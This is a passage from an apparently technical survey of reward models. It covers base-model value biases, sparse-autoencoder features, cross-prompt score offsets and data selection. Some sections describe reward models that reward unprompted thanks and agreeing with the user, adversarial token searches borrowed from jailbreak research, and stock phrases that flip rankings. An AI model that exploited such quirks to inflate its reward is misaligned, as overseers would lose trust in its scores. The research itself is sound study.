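The bottoms of the two lists differ more. The Gemma-based model gives its lowest scores to slurs and to words for murder and sexual violence. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring entries are mostly fragments of program code, but they also include "homosexuals", at −11.3. Christian and colleagues suspect that this low score comes from the preference data, where words for minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected answers, so an odd ranking may not be a trace of the base model.

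### How much of the difference the base model explains

The team computed Kendall's τ for each of the 45 pairs of the ten models. Kendall's τ is the share of token pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Pairs of models that share a base model have more similar rankings. The follow-up to this audit, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that 27% of the variance is associated with the base model (R² = 0.27).

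A shared developer, a similar size and a similar place on the RewardBench leaderboard also predict similar rankings. When one regression includes these three factors and the base model, leaderboard place accounts for almost all of the predictive power, and the evidence for the base model is weak (p < 0.10). The best combination uses leaderboard place, with a coefficient of 0.69, and the base model, with a coefficient of 0.05, and explains 80% of the variance. These two factors overlap heavily, because the three large Gemma models held places 2, 3 and 5, while the six Llama models lay between 10 and 20. Ten models are too few to separate the two effects, so the 27% figure is better read as the size of an association than as the base model's own contribution.

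The 2025 audit also found that common English words tend to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are also more common, which could produce the pattern by itself, so the team controlled for each word's emotional tone. The effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever", in two for "the best thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". A base model is trained to give common words a higher probability, but a reward model has no obvious reason to favour them. Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference may carry over from the base model.

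The reward models also resemble one another more than they resemble one large group of people. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and ideas with a Wikipedia page. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model's ranking of these items and the users' ranking, and 0.55 between the rankings of two reward models. Ignoring ties, this means that a reward model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models did so for about 78%. The users saw pictures and are not a representative sample, so the lower figure doesn't show how well the models match people's preferences in general. But something other than these users' preferences makes the models agree with one another, and it could as easily be shared preference data as shared pretraining.

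### Fifty-four prompts and two lists of words

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues replaced the anecdote about love and freedom with a measurement based on two concepts that psychologists call the Big Two. These are agency, the pursuit of one's own goals (with words such as "success", "skills" and "capability"), and communion, which concerns relationships with others (with words such as "love", "friends" and "relationships"). Other researchers had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each concept, so the team avoided choosing words to suit their hypothesis.

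The team also needed more than one question, so they combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word to make 27 positive prompts. They made 27 negative prompts in the same way, using "worst", "most terrible" and "most bad". For each prompt and each of the ten reward models from the 2025 audit, they took the median rank of the agency nouns and of the communion nouns.

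On the positive prompts, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, where the Llama models ranked communion words higher as the worst thing. This reversal is expected if the rankings reflect something like a value. The interaction between word list, base model and prompt type was significant at p < 0.001.

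The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. The two groups' averages lie about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. For two bell curves at that distance, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. Love and related words ranked near the top in both model families, but freedom was more prominent in the Llama models' rankings. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

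A second dictionary, built on five moral foundations, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care reversed clearly on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as "the best thing" also ranked them higher as "the worst thing", whereas a model that valued loyalty should rank loyalty words lower as "the worst thing". These differences may reflect how readily each network accepts certain words as an answer to any question, which would also be a trace of the base model but hardly a moral preference.

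### The same split before preference training

If the tilt comes from the base model, it should be present before preference training. Christian and colleagues gave the same 54 prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B as ordinary language models and recorded the probability each assigned to 82 nouns found in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split between agency and communion, with the same reversal on negative prompts (F = 58.3, p < 0.001), and so did the purely pretrained versions (F = 43.2, p < 0.001). The pretrained results indicate that at least part of the difference predates instruction tuning. Without them, the difference could be attributed entirely to Meta's and Google's instruction tuning, since most developers start from the instruction-tuned version.

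The team then compared the two networks over the whole vocabulary. As in DPO, the log-ratio of their probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, in this case the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Ranking tokens by the raw log-ratio is useless, because most tokens have tiny probabilities under both models and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be enormous. If "Freedom" rises from 10% under Gemma to 60% under Llama, its log-ratio is 1.8. A code fragment that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a log-ratio of 9.2, although neither model is at all likely to give it as an answer.

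The mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR) corrects for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the probability under the first model and q for the probability under the second,

MWLR = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

In the example, "Freedom" now gets ½ × 0.7 × 1.8 = 0.63 and the scrap of code gets 0.00000005. Swapping the two models only flips the sign, so one list shows what each model favours relative to the other.

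To test the measure on a known difference between models, the team fine-tuned Gemma to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words, such as "obedience", "duty" and "hierarchy". They then checked whether several candidate measures could identify the ten words by comparing the altered model with the original. The MWLR ranked all ten words in its top ten. It and one other weighted version performed best when the prompt format differed from the one used in training.

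For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the token with the highest MWLR is "Freedom", at 0.50. The lowest are the Markdown sign for bold type, at −0.51, and "Love", at −0.39. It is striking that "Freedom" and "Love" came out at the extremes, because the search was not restricted to words about values. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with 1 to 70 billion parameters and a Gemma 2 model with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap mostly grew with the size of either model.

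The weighted log-ratio measures which differences between Gemma and Llama would be visible in their answers. Because the weight is a probability that differs from token to token, the result is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, a score of zero means only that both models assign the token the same probability.

### Training the same data into different networks

Released reward models differ in their data and methods as well as their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the same settings. One set of runs used the 77,000 comparisons in a dataset from the developer Skywork. Another used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. They saved each model every 1,000 training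 steps and ran the token search on the saved copies.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The words whose scores changed most show the two models approaching each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families", "marriages" and "compromises" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The comparisons were evidently moving both models towards a common ranking that neither reached.

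The amount of data mattered more than its source. Roughly 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma substantially.

Further results from models that the team trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B suggest that 100,000 comparisons may not be enough to remove the base model's influence. These models favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based models did. Training on the Skywork data did not reduce their difference from the Llama-based models, and if anything increased it. After more than 100,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, the Qwen-based models still differed from both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models.

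The second concerns a pair of released models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, which still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Unusually, their developers kept the language head, the output layer that predicts the next token, and added a term to the loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text. This method was designed to protect what the base model knows, but it may well protect the base model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues make this point and call for experiments that separate the two causes.

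The study's own training runs used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. This could also make the inheritance look more durable, since training every weight might move the rankings further with the same data. But the study may understate how much is inherited, because it followed only two dimensions of value, and a base model may have leanings on hundreds of subjects that no preference dataset covers.

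### What a one-word answer can show

Users rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and preference datasets consist mostly of longer answers. The comparisons therefore provide little information about how "love" and "freedom" should rank as complete replies. This makes the prompt a good test of what the base model contributes, but the test may exaggerate how much of the base model's influence remains in the scores of ordinary answers.

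The 2025 audit includes a small check on longer answers. The team adapted a search method from jailbreak research, which starts from a string of filler tokens and keeps swapping tokens to push the score up or down. For the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" in Markdown bold scored 9.0 on the original prompt, compared with 4.6 for "LOVE" alone. The bold markers therefore add more than 4 points, while the first and twenty-second places in that model's list of single tokens are only 0.7 apart. As the team says, love still appears in the longer answer, and the patterns carry over qualitatively. But at least in this model, formatting can outweigh the differences in vocabulary that the single-token search was designed to detect.

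The longest strings the search found are barely language. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" mixes "authentic Love" with "Cheers friend" and stray punctuation. A policy under a KL penalty would almost never generate it. It is therefore still unclear how much a skew in single-token rankings affects the text of a trained policy, and neither study trained one to test this.

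### Features inside a reward model

Score comparisons can show that a leaning came with the base model, but not how it gets into the reward. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden vector h as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings the rebuilt vector ĥ close to h while penalising large or numerous nonzero entries in z. Each position in z is called a feature, and ideally it responds to something a person can recognise, such as web addresses. Researchers measure a feature's effect on the score by ablation, which means setting its entry to zero, running the rest of the network on the rebuilt vector, and seeing how the reward changes.

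Riggs's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post from mid-2024, is an early application of sparse autoencoders to a reward model. It opens with two points that bear on the scale of the scores. The first is that reward is relative, so a large positive or negative score has no objective meaning. The second, which Riggs calls an "unsubstantiated hypothesis of mine", is that most features already exist after pretraining, so preference training mainly uses concepts the network already has.

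The reward model had about 7 billion parameters. It started from GPT-J, an older open model, and was trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Riggs's collaborator Jannik Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers, with 32,000 features each. Ablating every feature one at a time would have been slow, so Riggs used a linear approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to matter most, then ablated those. The examples were the 2,000 comparisons with the largest margins, out of about 155,000.

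One feature in the twelfth layer responds to "know" after "I don't". In the comparison where it mattered most, ablating it raised the chosen answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected answer's score didn't change because the feature was inactive there, so the margin grew by 1.2. In a test Riggs wrote by hand, the intended answer, "I don't know", scored −7.19, below both "Paris is the capital of France" and a joke.

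Other features respond to parts of web addresses, such as the slashes after "https:", and all of them lower the score. An answer with a made-up address scored lower than one stating an irrelevant fact. Features that raise the score include one that responds to "No problem!" after "Thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain statement that France's capital is Paris raised the reward considerably, even though the user had not said thank you. Saying "You're right" to the user and admitting an error also raised the reward.

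Ablation usually closed only part of these gaps. Removing the five strongest features for web addresses did not raise the score of the made-up addresses to that of the irrelevant fact. Removing four features linked to the thanks restored the score to that of the plain answer in only two of the arrangements Riggs tried. The features therefore do affect the score, but they only partly explain it. Later layers were also harder to decompose. A commenter asked whether the same quirks could be found just by reading high-scoring answers and editing them, and the post has no experiment that settles this.

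### Which part came from the raters

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, counted strings in the training data. The table shows how many comparisons contain each string in only one of the two answers.

| String | Only in the preferred answer | Only in the rejected answer | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% |

So raters tended to reject answers with web addresses, and the reward model learned this. If a Bradley-Terry model could detect only whether an answer contained an address, the best penalty would be log(940/199), or 1.55 points. For "I don't know" it would be 0.33. Riggs measured a much larger change of 1.2 for the second feature, but that was the most extreme example and doesn't indicate the average. A fixed penalty is also crude, because raters preferred the answer with the address in 199 cases.

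These two features show why it is often wrong to divide a reward model's features into inherited and learned ones. A network trained on web text surely had some way to represent a web address before it was trained on comparisons, and the comparisons then made that feature lower the score. The thank-you feature is a different case. Riggs believed, but had not checked, that the assistant in the data never says "Thank you. No problem!" and instead answers a user's thanks with phrases like "My pleasure". If so, no rater ever rewarded "Thank you. No problem!", and its high score comes from how the network extends a preference to text outside its training data.

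In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) build on the string counts with a method that applies sparse autoencoders to preference data. It separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Across seven datasets, a few readable features account for most of the signal. What a dataset can measure matters here because the rest is left to the base model.

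### Testing whether the features come from pretraining

Later work allows a partial test of Riggs's hypothesis. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B to six reward models built on that network or its instruction-tuned version. If preference training had replaced the base model's features, the autoencoders should fail to reconstruct the reward models' hidden vectors.

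The autoencoders worked well in the first ten of the network's 32 layers, but their errors grew by orders of magnitude in later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the lower layers keep what they learned in pretraining and that fine-tuning reshapes the upper ones. The claim about the lower layers is convincing, but the result for the upper layers may be partly an artefact, because the autoencoders in Riggs's post also did badly in later layers even though they had been trained on the reward model itself.

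The same study looked for features that respond to formatting, using 500 pairs of answers with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. These features were mostly in layers 1 to 3 and carried over from one reward model to another. Suppressing ten of them improved accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of a benchmark where the worse answer often has the better formatting. So reward models from several developers detect formatting through features that their common base model already had. The experiment does not show that pretraining also determined how much these features change the score.

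A second test builds the reward on pretrained features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3, using about a billion tokens of web text and no preferences. They then froze its encoder, threw away the layers above it and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

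Training on Skywork's comparisons adjusted the weights w and the layers below the encoder. For example, a feature for harmful advice ended up with a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations with a positive weight. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's own Llama-based reward model. When a random layer of the same size replaced the encoder, the score fell to 68.4. Features learned from text alone are therefore good enough for a competitive reward model and better than random ones. The five-point difference is modest because the layers below were pretrained in both cases, and preference training could adapt them to either the encoder or the random layer.

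The team also reports that increasing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores on a set of safety prompts and left scores on other prompts almost unchanged. They interpret this as a stronger preference for safe answers. But if a feature is equally active in both answers to a prompt, raising its weight adds the same amount to both scores, which changes the offset c(x) but not the preference. The feature they chose did differ between good and bad answers, so some of the shift is probably a change in margins, though how much can't be determined from a plot of the scores.

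(A related design, *SparseRM* (2025), picks out the directions in an autoencoder that matter for preferences and trains a small reward model on those alone.)

In the comments to the 2024 post, Riggs attributed the silly features to an old base model and poor data, and expected a stronger reward model to do better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It describes reward models that reverse their ranking of two answers when someone adds a stock phrase to each. In one example, the model initially ranks "August 2, 1776" above "July 4, 1776" as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It reverses that order when the first answer gains a warning that it may be harmful or misleading and the second gains a line calling itself helpful and safe. A human reader might also hesitate over an answer with such a warning, so this is less absurd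 than rewarding unprompted thanks. Careful paraphrases without these labels could also reverse the ranking, though the procedure kept rewording the answers until the ranking changed. In both cases, a small set of autoencoder features became unusually active, and suppressing them repaired many of the rankings.

### No common zero or unit

The audits show inheritance only in the order of the scores. The token search ranks answers to one prompt, and the word-list tests use median ranks, so neither could detect an inherited zero or unit. But the 2025 audit also lists the average and spread of the raw scores on the "greatest thing" prompt, over the tokens all ten models share. Six of the models start from one of two networks or a tuned version of one.

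| Reward model | Base model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 | 3.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | −18.7 | 2.4 |

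Three reward models built on the same Gemma network have average scores of 1.9, −9.3 and −30.4 for the same answers to the same question, and the spread of their scores differs by a factor of eight. Training methods explain some of this variation, but two of the three models are successive versions from one developer. A score of −9 is ordinary in the newer version and six standard deviations above the average in the older one. If the base model set the zero or the unit of the scores, these numbers should be close.

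This doesn't quite rule out the idea that pretraining makes scores comparable between prompts. A single constant and a single unit for each model could explain the whole table, and the relative levels of different prompts might still come from the base model. One result hints that those levels vary in a way the comparisons did not require. In the search over short strings, the best answer found scored 9.4 for the "greatest thing" prompt and 8.3 for "the best thing ever", but only 4.6 for "the worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward model penalizes negative sentiment even when a negative answer is appropriate. The prompt could equally just have a lower offset, and scores for a handful of prompts can't distinguish between these explanations.

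## Selection tests: whether scores can be compared between prompts

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a language model only on good answers. A reward model has scored two pieces of career advice and two poems, and the developer keeps every answer that scores above 1.5.

| Answer | Original score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 3 | 1 |
| Weak advice | 1 | −1 |
| Good poem | 2 | 4 |
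| Weak poem | 0 | 2 |

With the original scores, the good advice and the good poem pass. The shift lowers the scores of both pieces of advice by 2 points and raises the scores of both poems by 2. The order within each prompt stays the same, but now both poems pass and neither piece of advice does. If readers rate a good answer 4 and a weak one 1, the average rating of the selected answers falls from 4 to 2.5.

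Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, so only a test on real answers can show whether a trained reward model's scores can be compared between prompts.

### Selecting from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) designed such a test in *Poolwise*. It pools the answers to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and measures their quality with ratings withheld from the reward model. It separately reports how well the model orders answers to the same prompt.

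The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one person rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four answers each, and the test keeps 454 of these 1,512 answers. Answers selected at random have an average rating of 2.83, and the 454 highest-rated answers average 3.73. Answers selected using scores from the six main reward models, which all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, average 3.20 to 3.33.

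A model could beat random selection just by finding the better answers within each prompt, so the team also removed the offsets. In reference centring, two small language models write twelve more answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and their average is subtracted from the scores of the four rated answers. Write a score as r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x), where q is quality on a scale common to all prompts. With bars for averages over the twelve extra answers, the centred score is

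r(x, y) − r̄(x) = q(x, y) + c(x) − [q̄(x) + c(x)] = q(x, y) − q̄(x)

Centring cancels the offset, whatever its value, along with the quality of the extra answers. It keeps every ranking within a prompt and changes only the level of each prompt's scores, which a loss on comparisons does not determine. If that level were mostly noise, removing it should improve the selection.

Instead, the selected answers got worse for all six models, and the 95% intervals excluded zero each time.

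| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating of selected answers | Change after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 |

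Centring worsened selection by the three models trained on comparisons at least about as much as by the three trained on ratings, although the comparison loss does not fix the level of a prompt's scores. For the first Skywork model, centring replaced half of the selected answers. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, against 3.31 for those they replaced, and the model's advantage over random selection fell from 0.44 points to 0.11. So the offsets of the models trained on comparisons carried information about quality.

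They were still far from accurate. Using the ratings to choose how many answers to take from each prompt, while keeping each model's order within prompts, would raise the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055 points. Both gains are upper bounds, because a single person's rating is partly chance. On this pool, nearly all the possible improvement would therefore come from comparing answers across prompts more accurately, which ordinary benchmarks for reward models don't test.

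### How far the result carries

The loss from centring appeared whether the test kept 10% of the pool or 70%. The loss also appeared when the team centred on the other rated answers to the same prompt, and when a third language model wrote the extra answers, though its size varied. When used as judges, the language models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

Two other pools use different measures of quality. The first has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Centring lowered the share of selected answers that followed every instruction, by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six models. The second has summaries of 500 news articles, scored by how much of the important content they cover. Centring made the selection worse for five models, clearly so for four of them, and hardly changed it for the sixth.

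The team also tested subtracting only part of the reference average, choosing the best fraction on half of the HelpSteer prompts and applying it to the other half. The best fraction was zero for every model, except for Tulu-3 on one of the halves. A formula with separate weights for a prompt's level and for differences within the prompt changed the result by no more than 0.02 points. In this pool, a simple correction could hardly improve on the weight that the raw scores already gave to differences between prompts.

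A fixed cut-off carries over to other prompts less well than a fixed percentage. For each model, the team found the score that kept 30% of the answers on half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, these cut-offs kept 26% to 35%. On the later HelpSteer2 dataset, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

Higher ratings don't guarantee better training data either. Filtering by raw scores keeps more answers from prompts whose answers are all good. These may be the easier prompts, and a developer may want the harder ones too. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two copies of a small language model, one on preference data filtered by raw scores and the other on data filtered by centred scores. The two training sets overlapped little, yet each trained model won only 50% to 51% of its comparisons with the starting model. The judges often changed their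 verdict when the answers swapped places, so the experiment can't establish that the choice of filter makes no difference.

### Training the level of each prompt

Released reward models differ in too many ways to show what causes good offsets, so the team trained its own from Qwen3 networks with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used groups of four rated answers. If r₁ to r₄ are the scores, h₁ to h₄ the ratings, and bars mark the averages over the group, the usual squared error splits in two:

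¼ Σ (r_j − h_j)² = ¼ Σ [(r_j − r̄) − (h_j − h̄)]² + (r̄ − h̄)²

The first term on the right compares differences within the prompt, so adding the same offset to all the prompt's scores does not change it. The second term pulls the prompt's average score towards its average rating. One version of the training used both terms. Another also used both, but replaced each prompt's average rating with that of a different prompt. The third used only the first term, which leaves the offset undetermined, as training on comparisons does.

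The three versions used the same 5,239 training prompts, the same settings and the same five random seeds. The table shows the results on 1,123 held-out prompts, where random selection gives 2.85.

| Target for the prompt's average | Selected rating, 0.6B | Pairs in the right order, 0.6B | Selected rating, 1.7B | Pairs in the right order, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% | 3.35 | 75.3% |
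| From another prompt | 3.18 | 73.7% | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.20 | 74.2% | 3.23 | 76.1% |

The version without a target was the most accurate at ordering answers to the same prompt at both sizes. However, the answers it selected were rated about 0.1 points lower than those selected by the version with correct targets, which did better with every seed. A developer who chose among these models by the usual measure, accuracy on answers to the same prompt, would pick the wrong one for filtering data.

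In a second experiment, the team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter network on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, again with the three kinds of target, and tested the models on HelpSteer. Centring lowered the selected rating by 0.14 points with the correct targets, 0.16 with no target and 0.07 with targets from other prompts. The rating fell at least as much for the network trained without a target as for the one trained on the correct levels, which is the most direct evidence that useful offsets can arise without supervision. Training a network towards the wrong levels made its offsets less useful.

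Offsets explain only part of the advantage of correct targets. After centring, the version with correct targets still selected answers rated 0.06 points higher than those selected by the version without a target. Since centring cancels every offset, the remaining advantage must come from better ranking of answers within prompts or from the sizes of the margins on different prompts.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the same pairs ordered slightly more of them correctly than the squared error without a target, but gave a lower selected rating, 3.04 compared with 3.16. Neither loss constrains the offsets. The two models also had different training settings, so the loss function may not explain the difference in rating, but the result fits the earlier argument that offsets depend on the path of training. Bradley-Terry runs that differed only in the seed ranged from 2.97 to 3.11.

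### Where the useful offsets come from

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, used a different method to find regularities in the offsets. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models, scored them with reward models trained on comparisons, and tried to predict each prompt's average score from the prompt alone. To do this, they applied a linear formula to an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from the text. For one reward model, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores on held-out prompts, depending on which language model wrote the answers. Within single categories, such as maths or coding, it explained 19% to 50%.

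Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require any of this, and they offer two speculative explanations. Training data usually contain many prompts with few answers each, which may push a network towards one scale for all prompts. Raters may also reject some kinds of answer, such as refusals, whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

But predictable offsets need not be correct. An offset of 5 for all career advice would be perfectly predictable but unrelated to quality. The team's practical application doesn't test whether the offsets are correct either. It sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score, and the offset cancels because the averages it compares are all for the same prompt.

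Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran several diagnostics that help to separate the possible explanations. They measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts:

between-prompt share = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

On HelpSteer, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 reward models and judges, and 0.26 for the human ratings. Noise in the ratings lowers the human figure, and correcting for it gives 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of a single rater. On HelpSteer2, the human share was about zero, while the six main models still had shares of 0.34 to 0.64. Reward models' scores therefore differ between prompts even where the raters' averages don't.

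**Features that make an answer good anywhere.** If clarity earns points on every prompt, prompts with clear answers will have high average scores. To test this, the team rescored the HelpSteer answers after replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The four answers to each original prompt still had similar scores, as expected if, for example, all four are poems. But across prompts, the correlation between average score and average rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Qualities visible without the prompt therefore explain little of the original correlation, unless the odd instruction itself distorted the scores.

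The models' scores depend heavily on whether an answer fits its prompt. When the team attached HelpSteer2 answers to random other prompts, the six models' scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. An answer scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four others 88% to 99% of the time. This suggests that comparisons within prompts teach the network to reward answers that do what the prompt asks, and that the same weights then apply to every prompt. If all four answers to a hard question fail, all four would get low scores, without the network needing a separate estimate of how good the answers to that prompt usually are.

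**Easy prompts.** A network might also score answers to some prompts higher regardless of what they say. The team paired every HelpSteer2 prompt with the same stock reply, a thank-you and a promise to do one's best. For the three models trained on comparisons, the correlation between this reply's score and the average score of the real answers was 0.26 to 0.40. For the three trained on ratings, it ranged from −0.30 to 0.18. So part of the score level comes from the prompt, at least in the first group, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the average scores.

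On single-turn prompts, all 17 released models in this test gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings of the two halves differed by only 0.05, so some of the gap in model scores is clearly error. A developer who filters a pool of answers to different prompts by raw score will drop too many answers to long prompts.

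Offsets can help only if some prompts have better answers than others, according to the raters. To check this, the team correlated a model's average score on half of each prompt's answers with the average rating of the other half. On HelpSteer the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the ratings of the two halves. On HelpSteer2 it was close to zero, but so was the correlation between the two halves' ratings.

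Reddit comments are a harder case for the reward models. Across posts, votes on one half of a post's comments correlated at 0.54 with votes on the other half, so posts differ consistently in the votes their comments get. But the models' scores on one half correlated with votes on the other at no more than 0.09. Votes depend partly on how many people saw a post, which a reward model has no information about. Even so, offsets that are useful on HelpSteer may not be useful for another measure of quality.

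A final diagnostic predicts an answer's score from its own rating and the rating of another answer to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, the second rating had a positive weight for every model. For the six main models, when the other answer's rating was one standard deviation higher, an answer with the same rating scored 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations higher. A perfect judge of quality would also produce a positive weight, because a single rating is noisy and the second rating adds information about how good answers to that prompt tend to be. The positive weight is therefore not by itself evidence that the models are biased towards certain prompts.

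### When the level gets in the way

For other uses, such as choosing among answers to the same prompt, agreement about which prompts score higher on average is misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 over all answers, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When the judge picked the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would bring.

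Ties made this worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of cases. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which makes both percentages look better.

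Landesberg's findings on whether the prompt's level is useful are compatible with those of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, because they concern different decisions. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the level cancels, and counting agreement about it makes the judge look better than it is. Selection from a pool depends on the level, so accuracy within prompts can mislead by leaving it out, as it did in the matched training runs.

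The level is also a nuisance in reinforcement learning, where the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't depend on it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, learn an offset for the prompt template and subtract it before optimising the policy. Centring harmed selection, but the two results don't conflict because this subtraction serves another purpose.

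Offsets can also distort an audit for biases. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measure how much a reward model relies on a feature such as length by regressing scores on features. If prompts that call for long answers have high offsets, a regression across all prompts could show a preference for length even if length made no difference within any prompt. Lamparth and colleagues note that adding an offset that depends only on the prompt changes their basic measure but not the trained policy, and they give a version of the measure that these offsets don't affect.

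### Whether the right order is enough

Selection from a pool uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model could do it perfectly without measuring how much better one answer is than another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, build a theory on this idea. They call a learned reward r̂ order-consistent with the true reward r if

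[r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)] [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] > 0

for any two different combinations of prompt and answer. The product is positive when both rewards prefer the same one. In that case r̂ = h(r) for some function h that always rises, and keeping the top 30% by r̂ gives the same set as keeping the top 30% by r.

The definition covers pairs with different prompts, so it requires much more than ordinary benchmarks test. If a model ranks responses correctly only within each prompt, its scores can follow a different increasing function for each prompt, and selection from a pool that mixes prompts could be badly wrong.

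An increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change the results of methods that sample answers and keep the best. Sun and colleagues make this claim about optimisation in general, but it fails for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also depends on the sizes of the scores, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

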